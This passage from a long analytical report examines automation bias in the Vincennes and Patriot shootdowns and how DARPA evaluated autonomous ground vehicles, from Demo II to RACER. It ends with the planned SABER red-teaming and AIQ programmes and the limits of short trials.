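Fogarty's report suggested that stress had led crew members to unconsciously distort the information to fit the attack they expected, which it called "scenario fulfillment". In a 1992 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, Kristen Dotterway proposed another cause. Aegis had changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to a distant American aircraft that was descending. Anyone who asked about the old number could have received accurate data on that aircraft instead of the airliner.

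The inquiry concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. The Navy had a strong interest in protecting the reputation of an expensive new system, but data from a nearby frigate, USS Sides, also showed the airliner climbing, so the conclusion is credible for the radar. It is less reassuring about the whole system, because the crew had to work out from the display whether the airliner was climbing or descending. Reviewing the report, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended improvements to the displays.

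The crew, not fixed rules, mistook the airliner for a fighter, even though the height and speed the computer had recorded were evidence that they were wrong. If they had relied more on that data, they might not have fired.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

In the Iraq War, by contrast, crews relied too heavily on automation. On 23 March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had misclassified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar.

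The software classified objects by measurements such as speed and flight path. In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry reported that the criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad. They covered many kinds of missile from around the world, although the threat from Iraq was much narrower. A Tornado descending towards its base near the battery fitted these criteria.

Several safeguards failed at once. The Tornado did not answer the battery's identification signal, probably because its equipment had lost power without warning the crew. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second type of signal. Some of its communications equipment had not arrived from the United States, so it had worse information about friendly flights than it should have had.

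The Patriot's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The inquiry found that the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the software, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Under their rules, waiting was considered more dangerous than firing by mistake, which made sense only if the software's classifications were usually right.

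On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White, after the system falsely reported a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre writes that after the Tornado's loss, crews kept their launchers on standby so that the system could not fire by itself. This precaution relied on everyone remembering what the system would do once the launchers were taken off standby. When the false report appeared, a commander ordered the launchers to be made ready, and the system launched because it was still set to fire automatically.

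The Defense Science Board's 2005 review of the Patriot found that the system had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and had probably destroyed them all. But the board also found that identification signals worked poorly, that batteries had too little information about other aircraft, and that the Patriot's largely automatic operation did not suit the war. The system was designed for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq it faced nine missiles among about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft.

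Rare targets cause the same problem here as in target recognition, where they make false alarms common. If the software had wrongly labelled one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false missile reports, and nearly a third of its missile reports would have been wrong. In an attack with 900 real missiles, the same four errors would have made up less than 0.5% of the reports, and trusting the label would have been much safer.

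The board recommended giving operators more control, with changes to the software, displays and training. The Army made changes in all three areas. But John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot for many years, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that training was still inadequate. A crew that spends hours watching a system work correctly must be able to recognise a rare error within seconds, and routine drills give little practice at that.

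More human control also does not fully solve the problem. It might have saved the Tornado, but the crew of the Vincennes had control and misread accurate information. Operators in both cases needed a quick way to check an identification against independent evidence.

### Experiments with faulty advisers

Psychologists have studied similar mistakes in civilian work, where researchers can control when the adviser is wrong. In *Human Interaction with an "Intelligent" Machine* (1987), Emilie Roth, Kevin Bennett and David Woods watched technicians use an expert system to find faults in electromechanical equipment. The program specified what to measure, prompted the technician for the result and then selected the next step. Its designers had treated the technician mainly as a data collector for the program.

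The program worked as long as the repair followed the expected path. If a technician misread an instruction or entered a wrong value, or if the equipment behaved in a way the rules did not cover, the program could pursue the wrong fault. Technicians who formed their own ideas about the fault and steered the program back did better than those who only followed its instructions. The researchers did not assign technicians to either approach, so some of the difference may reflect skill.

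In a controlled experiment reported in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (1997), Philip Smith, Elaine McCoy and Charles Layton gave airline flight planners one of three versions of a program for routing aircraft around bad weather. In the first, planners sketched their own routes and the computer calculated the consequences. In the second, they could set conditions and ask the computer for a route that met them. The third suggested a route at the start.

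In one case, the program recommended a poor route because its model did not properly handle uncertainty about the weather. People who saw the recommendation early were considerably more likely to choose a poor route than those who had sketched their own. The recommendation affected how they looked at the problem, so asking them to approve it afterwards was a weak safeguard.

For *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulation, some with a computer that warned them of important events. When the computer failed to give a warning, the students using it noticed 59% of the events, compared with 97% for those working without it. When it gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, although their instruments were correct and they knew that the computer could make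 mistakes.

None of these experiments was military. The technicians' work most resembles a commander's use of an expert system, because the program controlled which questions they considered. The flight planners' work resembles staff planning, and the students' task resembles the Patriot crew's decision. But a student in a simulator has less training than a missile crew and nothing to fear from a wrong answer. Fear could make a crew check more carefully or fire sooner. The direction of the effect is more likely to transfer to military use than the percentages are.

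In a more recent experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 civilian adults in nine countries a military task, identifying aircraft, sometimes with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. This suggests that a short introduction to an AI tool could increase overreliance, although the study compared people who already differed in experience and did not test training.

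The Air Force's planning trials since 2025 have used real crews and current software, but the published results mostly cover the speed and quality of plans. A more direct measure of reliance would be how often crews accepted invalid plans and rejected valid ones.

### Inquiries, experiments and operational tests compared

The Vincennes and Patriot inquiries can explain a single decision in far more detail than any of these experiments, because investigators had recordings, equipment and witnesses and could trace an error from a setting or rule to a missile launch. But governments ordered the inquiries because people had died, and a crew that correctly ignored a false label would probably not have prompted one. These cases therefore cannot show how often crews catch such errors.

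Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during about 41,000 flights, or one in 20,500, but this rate does not show how reliably crews caught the software's errors. Many of those flights never came near a battery, and the figure does not show how many aircraft the software misclassified. If the software made four serious errors and crews caught two, they missed half of them, whereas if it made 200 and crews caught 198, they missed 1%. The remedy would be better supervision in the first case and much better software in the second.

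Experiments can measure the failure rate because researchers know every error they have introduced. But to get enough data in an hour or two, they usually make errors much more common than they would be in service. Participants may become suspicious after a few mistakes, while a real crew might see none for months, so an experiment could underestimate how much a crew would trust a system that is nearly always right.

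Operational tests can combine some of the strengths of combat inquiries and experiments. The Sergeant York trials used soldiers, real equipment and simulated attacks, and a recorder logged what the crews did and when. The Army could use the same method to study reliance on automation by adding a few false labels to long exercises and counting how many the crews caught. The exercises would need to run for many hours to keep the errors rare, and the crews would need to not know when to expect them.

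## Trials on terrain the developers had not seen

Engineers who know a route before a test can prepare for it. In a blind trial, somebody other than the developers runs the test, on ground or data that the developers have not seen. Radar researchers also tested their systems under extended operating conditions, but they usually changed one known condition at a time, while new ground changes many at once. DARPA did not test ground vehicles in blind trials until the early 2000s, more than ten years after the ALV's rehearsed runs.

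### Demo II and Demo III

The Demo II project, which ran from 1992 to 1998, put cameras and computers on HMMWVs, the Army's standard light trucks. They measured distance by comparing the views from a pair of cameras. The National Research Council reports how far away the system could detect obstacles of different sizes, and what speed each distance allowed:

| Obstacle | Detection distance | Speed |
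|---|---|---|
| Foam rocks, 1.5 metres high | 40 metres | 32 km/h |
| 40 cm high | 10 metres | 13 km/h |
| 20 cm high | 6 metres | 5 km/h |

The experiments with the foam rocks had no other obstacles. On ground with obstacles 20 cm high, the same truck would have had to drive at less than a sixth of the speed, and it could not reliably detect anything smaller. The organisers' choice of obstacles therefore largely determined how fast the vehicle appeared to be.

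Demo II also used ALVINN to follow roads. Networks trained on paved roads worked well on dirt roads, a clear improvement on Pomerleau's early results. But one network trained on a road with tall grass on both sides had trouble after the grass had been cut and turned brown.

By the end of Demo II, nobody had shown that the vehicles could drive in wet weather or through smoke and dust, and the night experiments had reached only 5 mph on a paved road. The Army's Demo III followed from 1998 to 2001 with a smaller, purpose-built vehicle, and its organisers again selected obstacles that the sensors could detect.

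### PerceptOR's blind trials

DARPA changed how it ran trials with PerceptOR (Perception for Off-Road Robotics). *The DARPA PerceptOR evaluation experiments* (Krotkov, Fish and colleagues, 2007) describes six experiments run by a group independent of the developers. The teams could not rehearse and knew little about the courses in advance. The vehicles' remote operators could not see a course until testing had finished.

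Keeping the operators away from the course mattered because an operator who had walked the route could guide the vehicle by radio around a ditch that its sensors had missed. The run would then look like a success for the software.

The vehicles made 296 runs, covering 130 km in 110 hours, an average of about 440 metres per run and 1.2 km/h. By the end of the programme, the most reliable system typically drove through desert at 2.4 km/h and covered 90% of the distance autonomously.

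The ALV had driven cross-country at 3.5 to 5 km/h in the late 1980s, with far less computing power. The comparison is rough because the vehicles and terrain were different, but it supports the National Research Council's warning that the ALV's speeds on selected routes were a poor predictor of its speeds on unknown ground.

The 90% figure means the vehicle needed help over about 100 metres of every kilometre. It does not show how often a person stepped in, because those 100 metres could be one long stretch or 20 short ones.

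Emergency stops per kilometre fell by a factor of 22 during the programme, but this ratio does not show how reliable the vehicles became. They could have ended the programme stopping every kilometre or every 10 km, depending on whether they started at 22 stops per kilometre or 2.2.

The testers also measured the data sent to the vehicles per unit of distance, which fell by a factor of 46. This data included operators' commands, so the drop suggests that people were giving much less help, although more efficient messages could explain some of it. *Toward Reliable Off Road Autonomous Vehicles Operating in Challenging Environments*, a paper by Carnegie Mellon's PerceptOR team, lists failure rate and success in reaching route points among the other measures, so a vehicle could no longer do well just by going fast.

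### LAGR and identical robots

In most earlier programmes, each team built or adapted its own vehicle, so a team with better tyres could appear to have better software. DARPA avoided this problem in LAGR (Learning Applied to Ground Vehicles), which ran from 2004 to 2008. It gave each of eight teams two identical 100 kg robots, as Jackel, Hackett and colleagues (2007) explain in *How DARPA Structures Its Robotics Programs to Improve Locomotion and Navigation*.

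The teams wrote software at their own sites and sent it to DARPA every month. DARPA's testers loaded it onto an identical robot, ran it on a course about 100 metres long, and returned the full records so that the teams could study their mistakes. The testers changed the course every month to stop teams memorising it. The general locations were fairly predictable, since about 70% of the tests took place at Fort Belvoir, Virginia, and the rest in New Hampshire and Texas.

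Courses differed in difficulty, so the testers also ran the same earlier program on each one and divided every team's speed by that program's speed. Suppose the earlier program averages 0.4 metres a second in open woodland and 0.2 in thick scrub. A team that averages 0.6 in the woodland and 0.4 in the scrub scores 1.5 and 2. The team drove more slowly in the scrub, but its improvement over the earlier program was proportionally larger there.

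All eight teams beat the standard program at the end of the first phase, by factors of 1.2 to 2.2. Jackel, who had created the programme, and his co-authors contrast this with the previous decade, when off-road speed had only doubled, and conclude that LAGR had cut the time needed to double performance to less than three years. The comparison is generous, because the slowest team had improved by only 20% and the small robots could not cross a solid obstacle more than about 5 cm high.

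Testing on unseen ground is expensive because a team can study a course after one test, so the next test needs a new course. DARPA had this problem in a related programme for small walking robots, which crossed specially made boards of artificial terrain. New boards cost so much that the testers sometimes turned or tilted an old one instead.

### How far the ALV led to blind trials

No programme document shows that the ALV alone caused the change, and the best evidence for a connection is indirect. Jackel and colleagues cited the National Research Council's 2002 report, which had criticised the ALV's selected routes, and complained of tests held "under carefully selected conditions to ensure a high probability of success". The complaint fits the ALV's demonstrations well, but Jackel and colleagues did not name the vehicle. Their complaint about "brittle, scripted behavior" was about the ten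 years before LAGR, when the ALV had already ended. The council's report also cannot have prompted PerceptOR, which was already under way when the report appeared.

Demo II makes it less likely that the ALV led directly to the change in DARPA's testing methods, because such a change would be expected to appear in Demo II. Herman of the National Institute of Standards and Technology reported that the institute held a workshop in September 1992 on how to evaluate the Demo II vehicles. DARPA was therefore thinking about measurement only a few years after the ALV, yet the project still used selected obstacles and rehearsed scenarios.

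Jackel and his co-authors also give practical reasons for LAGR's method. Sending software was cheaper than sending vehicles and engineers to a central site, and monthly tests gave quicker feedback than one large demonstration. The ALV, as the first of several programmes with the same weakness, probably influenced the choice of method, but slow progress in the 1990s and the difficulty of comparing teams are better documented causes.

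### The Grand Challenge races

DARPA also held an open competition on terrain the developers had not seen. In March 2004 it offered $1 million for the fastest unmanned vehicle to drive about 230 km through the Mojave Desert within ten hours. Fifteen vehicles qualified and none finished. Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm went farthest, about 12 km, before it got stuck beside the track on a bend.

In October 2005, 23 vehicles started a 212 km course for a $2 million prize, and five finished. Stanley, a Volkswagen Touareg that Stanford University had modified, won in 6 hours and 54 minutes, averaging 31 km/h. All but one of the 23 went farther than Sandstorm had in 2004.

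The race only partly tested the vehicles on unfamiliar terrain. DARPA revealed the route just two hours before the start, but it supplied closely spaced points for the vehicles to follow, along with speed limits and the width of the permitted corridor. Teams had also spent months practising in similar desert.

Stanley drove 13 times faster than the best PerceptOR system, partly because it had to stay on a track and avoid whatever was on it, while a PerceptOR vehicle had to find a way through rough country. Jackel and colleagues wrote that vehicles could drive more than 100 km when the route was accurate to a few metres and had few obstacles, but did poorly in rough country with widely spaced waypoints.

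### How Stanley learned the colour of the road

Stanley's roof-mounted lasers measured the shape of the ground up to about 25 metres ahead. At 60 km/h, that gives the vehicle 1.5 seconds to react. Its camera could see the road to about 70 metres, which gives just over four seconds, but a camera records colours rather than the shape of the ground. Hendrik Dahlkamp, Adrian Kaehler and their colleagues described how they combined the two in *Self-supervised Monocular Road Detection in Desert Terrain* (2006):

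1. The lasers measure the ground just ahead, and the software marks an area that is flat enough to drive on.
2. The software finds the same area in the camera picture and takes its pixels as samples of safe ground.
3. It sorts the samples into a few groups of similar colours, and records each group's average and how much its colours vary.
4. It merges these groups with similar ones from earlier pictures. A new group that matches none of them replaces the stored group with the least support.
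5. It marks pixels in the rest of the picture as drivable if they are close enough to one of the stored groups.

The software repeated this continuously as Stanley drove. If the track changed from grey gravel to red dirt, the lasers would measure the dirt as flat and the software would add its colour to the stored groups, so nobody had to anticipate the change.

The ALV based its colour rule on samples from the area it had labelled as road in the previous picture, so one mistake could lead to another. Stanley used lasers to choose its samples. Lasers do not depend on ground colour or sunlight, so a colour classification error could not affect which samples came next.

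Shadows could still cause errors. When Stanley approached a shaded stretch of road that its lasers had not yet reached, the dark pavement might match none of the stored colours, and the camera software would then treat the shadow as the end of the road. This mistake was fairly harmless because the Stanford team used the camera only to limit Stanley's speed and used the lasers to control steering. The vehicle would slow down, measure the shaded ground and learn its colour.

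A hazard the same colour as the road is more dangerous. If a ditch contains the same dirt as the track, the camera software will mark it as drivable until the lasers are close enough to measure it. By then, a vehicle travelling at a speed chosen for 70 metres of clear road might not have time to stop.

The method also depends on accurate laser readings. A dust cloud can reflect a laser like a solid object, and still water can reflect it away from the sensor. Tall grass looks like a wall to the lasers, even if a vehicle could push through it. Each of these errors would give the software a wrong map of the ground nearby, and it might then learn the wrong colours from that map. Desert racing exposed Stanley to plenty of dust but very little grass or water.

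### RACER's speeds and missing intervention counts

DARPA's RACER (Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency) program, which began in 2021, gave its teams the same two-tonne buggies, sensors and computers. LAGR had also used common hardware, but on much smaller vehicles.

In March 2023 the vehicles made more than 55 runs at Fort Irwin, in the Mojave, according to DARPA's *RACER's off-road autonomous vehicles teams navigate third test* (2023). They covered 396 km in 24.6 hours, averaging 16 km/h and reaching about 40 km/h. Nobody was on board, but a safety operator followed in another vehicle. The teams had driven at Fort Irwin a year earlier, so the terrain was not new to them.

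The next experiment, in Texas in late 2023, was much closer to a blind trial. DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024) reports that the two teams had never driven in the area or received sensor data from it, and had no practice before the official runs. The ground had thick vegetation, rocks, hidden ditches and creek crossings. The vehicles completed more than 30 runs of 5 to 16 km, totaling over 240 km, and reached 48 km/h. DARPA says they performed equally well at night.

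These results are far better than PerceptOR's, even allowing for bigger vehicles. But the teams could improve their software on site between runs, so the terrain became more familiar as the experiment went on. Separate results for the first run on each course would show how well the software handled new terrain before anyone adjusted it.

DARPA did not report how often a person had to intervene in Texas, although reducing interventions was a goal of that phase. Even if nobody intervened in 240 km, the true rate could be as high as about one intervention every 80 km (the upper 95% confidence limit). At that rate, a vehicle on a 15 km scouting trip would have a 17% chance of needing help, possibly where nobody could safely reach it.

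*RACER's finish line* (2026), DARPA's account of the programme's last tests, emphasises how quickly engineers can adapt the software. The programme manager, Stuart Young, said that retraining for a new environment takes a day instead of weeks. This would be very useful to an army arriving in unfamiliar terrain, but new terrain can still require retraining, and somebody has to notice that the old model is no longer good enough, as with the radar in DARPA's founding plan.

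DARPA also continued to use demonstrations. On 15 October 2026, four RACER vehicles searched for targets at Fort Knox, Kentucky, in front of about two dozen visitors, according to OKDIARIO's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*. An operator marked a passable corridor, and the vehicles drove through it using their own sensors. A person had to approve the simulated rocket attack at the end.

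Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* reports that the vehicles can drive off-road at least as fast as any person, while OKDIARIO describes human speed as the programme's minimum goal. Timing the vehicles against human drivers on the same unfamiliar course would provide much better evidence than either statement.

### Trouble with plants, wet ground and dust

Vegetation has been difficult for autonomous vehicles since the ALV, whose laser could mistake a bush for a solid obstacle, and it remained so in November 2026. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) describes a robot whose software added tall grass and overhanging plants to its height map, so the map showed the path as narrower than it was or blocked by a wall that did not exist. The robot also sometimes crashed or lost traction on roots, loose stones and slippery gravel because its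 map was not detailed enough.

The robot's developers suggest removing plants from the laser data before making the map, but a filter that removes grass may also remove a thin tree trunk.

*Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability* (2025) gives the kind of detail that DARPA left out. On one long route, a person had to intervene eight times:

- Five times, the robot lost traction on wet ground.
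- Twice, it failed to detect small trees. They were outside the camera's view and hidden from the laser by the posts that held the sensors.
- Once, the software smoothed out a series of tight turns too much and would not have passed safely between the trees.

Perception can fail even when the software correctly classifies everything it receives. No sensor recorded the trees, for example, so better colour learning would not have helped. The trouble on wet ground came mainly from the tyres, so a single count of interventions would have mixed two very different faults.

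These were research robots, so their faults do not show how often an Army vehicle would fail. The Texas runs suggest that RACER's software copes fairly well with vegetation and darkness. Dust is harder to judge, because engineers have measured how dust, rain and snow affect laser scanners, but there is much less evidence of how the resulting errors affect driving. A useful trial would repeat the same route in clean air and in the dust behind another vehicle, and count the stops on each run.

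### Exercises with an opposing force

An enemy, unlike a tree or a ditch, can move to wherever a vehicle is most likely to fail. Exercises against human opponents are therefore closer to war than blind trials are, and soldiers have recently begun to use autonomous vehicles in them.

In November 2025 the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment used RACER vehicles for long-range scouting in a live exercise at Fort Irwin. One sergeant told DARPA that the system was working very well for the unit's needs, but DARPA did not publish how many trips the vehicles completed.

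Overland AI (2026), a company that grew out of RACER research, reported on four of its vehicles in a month-long Army exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. The vehicles operated by day and night over distances of more than 10 km. In one mission, soldiers sent a vehicle 8 km to resupply a sniper team and used another as a decoy. The company says the vehicles cut the time needed to distribute supplies by about half. It does not mention interventions, breakdowns or losses, but it had little reason to include them in an announcement of its own success.

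The military is buying such vehicles anyway, and the Marine Corps awarded a $20 million production contract in June 2026 (Seck, 2026, *USMC awards $20 million contract for first autonomous ground vehicles*). Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026) reports that the Army plans to assess vehicles for clearing minefields and other obstacles in early 2027. It also describes an encouraging Army study of mixed human and robot formations, but the study was a simulation with 13 soldiers, so it could not test whether the vehicles would get stuck.

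### What SABER and AIQ are meant to measure

An opponent in an exercise may hide, block a road or "shoot" a vehicle, but usually does not attack the vehicle's software. DARPA's SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is meant to fill this gap with a red team, a group that plays the attacker. The team might put a misleading pattern on an object, tamper with a sensor or corrupt training data.

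Researchers have known since about 2014 that they can manipulate a program by controlling its input. DARPA's *SABER* points out that most tests took place in simulations or under carefully controlled conditions, so DARPA considers the real risks to battlefield systems "largely unknown". An attack that works on a clean photograph might fail on a muddy vehicle seen from a distance, so laboratory results could exaggerate the danger or miss it.

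SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes a plan, lasting about two years, for a red team to spend nine months on four exercises with ground vehicles and then repeat the process with drones. In DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), one questioner assumed that the ground vehicle would be RACER's and asked whether defeating a single sensor would count. DARPA answered that the team would need to consider several sensors.

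That requirement is sensible because lasers may still detect an obstacle after an attacker has fooled the camera. But the sensors are not always independent. In a design like Stanley's, an attacker who fooled the laser could also make the camera software learn the wrong colours.

DARPA does not appear to have published any SABER results yet. In May 2026, the software company Kitware announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests (Kitware, 2026), so much of the work may still be ahead.

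DARPA's AIQ (Artificial Intelligence Quantified) looks for mathematical guarantees of what generative AI can do and when it will fail. *AIQ* criticises the usual method of testing AI systems with quizzes, because a system might answer differently if somebody reworded the question. Parnas made a similar point about ordinary software in 1985.

Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes a $3.7 million contract to evaluate this work, but no results seem to be public. Any guarantee will also apply only to conditions that somebody has defined mathematically. Reworded questions are easier to define this way than a muddy hillside, and a new enemy tactic is harder still.

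### Long service and ordinary maintenance

Even a good blind trial can miss faults that would appear often in regular use, because it is short. RACER's 24.6 hours of driving at Fort Irwin average about two hours for each of its 12 vehicles. A fault that stops a vehicle once every 50 hours on average would have a 61% chance of not appearing in those 24.6 hours. A unit that drove ten such vehicles for five hours a day would see the fault about once a day.

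Some faults also develop slowly. If months of rough driving bent a camera mount by 2 degrees, the vehicle would make the same kind of distance error as the ALV did when its body rocked, even though the software had passed every test with the mount straight. A scratched lens or a loose cable could have a similar effect, and a mechanic might not notice the fault if the vehicle still drove.

*AlphaTruck* (2026) describes a one-fifth-scale truck that drove off-road at 22 to 36 km/h. Through repeated use, its developers found that reliability depended partly on keeping the computers cool, allowing for delays between sensing and steering, and making the truck easy to repair. In most trials, the engineers who built a vehicle are nearby to fix it, whereas an Army unit has to rely on its own mechanics and spare parts.

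The Army could measure this by giving vehicles to an ordinary unit for several months and recording every stop, repair and human intervention. It may soon have the chance, as Defense Daily's *Army Picks Carnegie Robotics To Be Autonomy Provider For Heavy Logistics Trucks* reports that the Army aims to issue prototype self-driving trucks to a unit by the middle of fiscal 2027.
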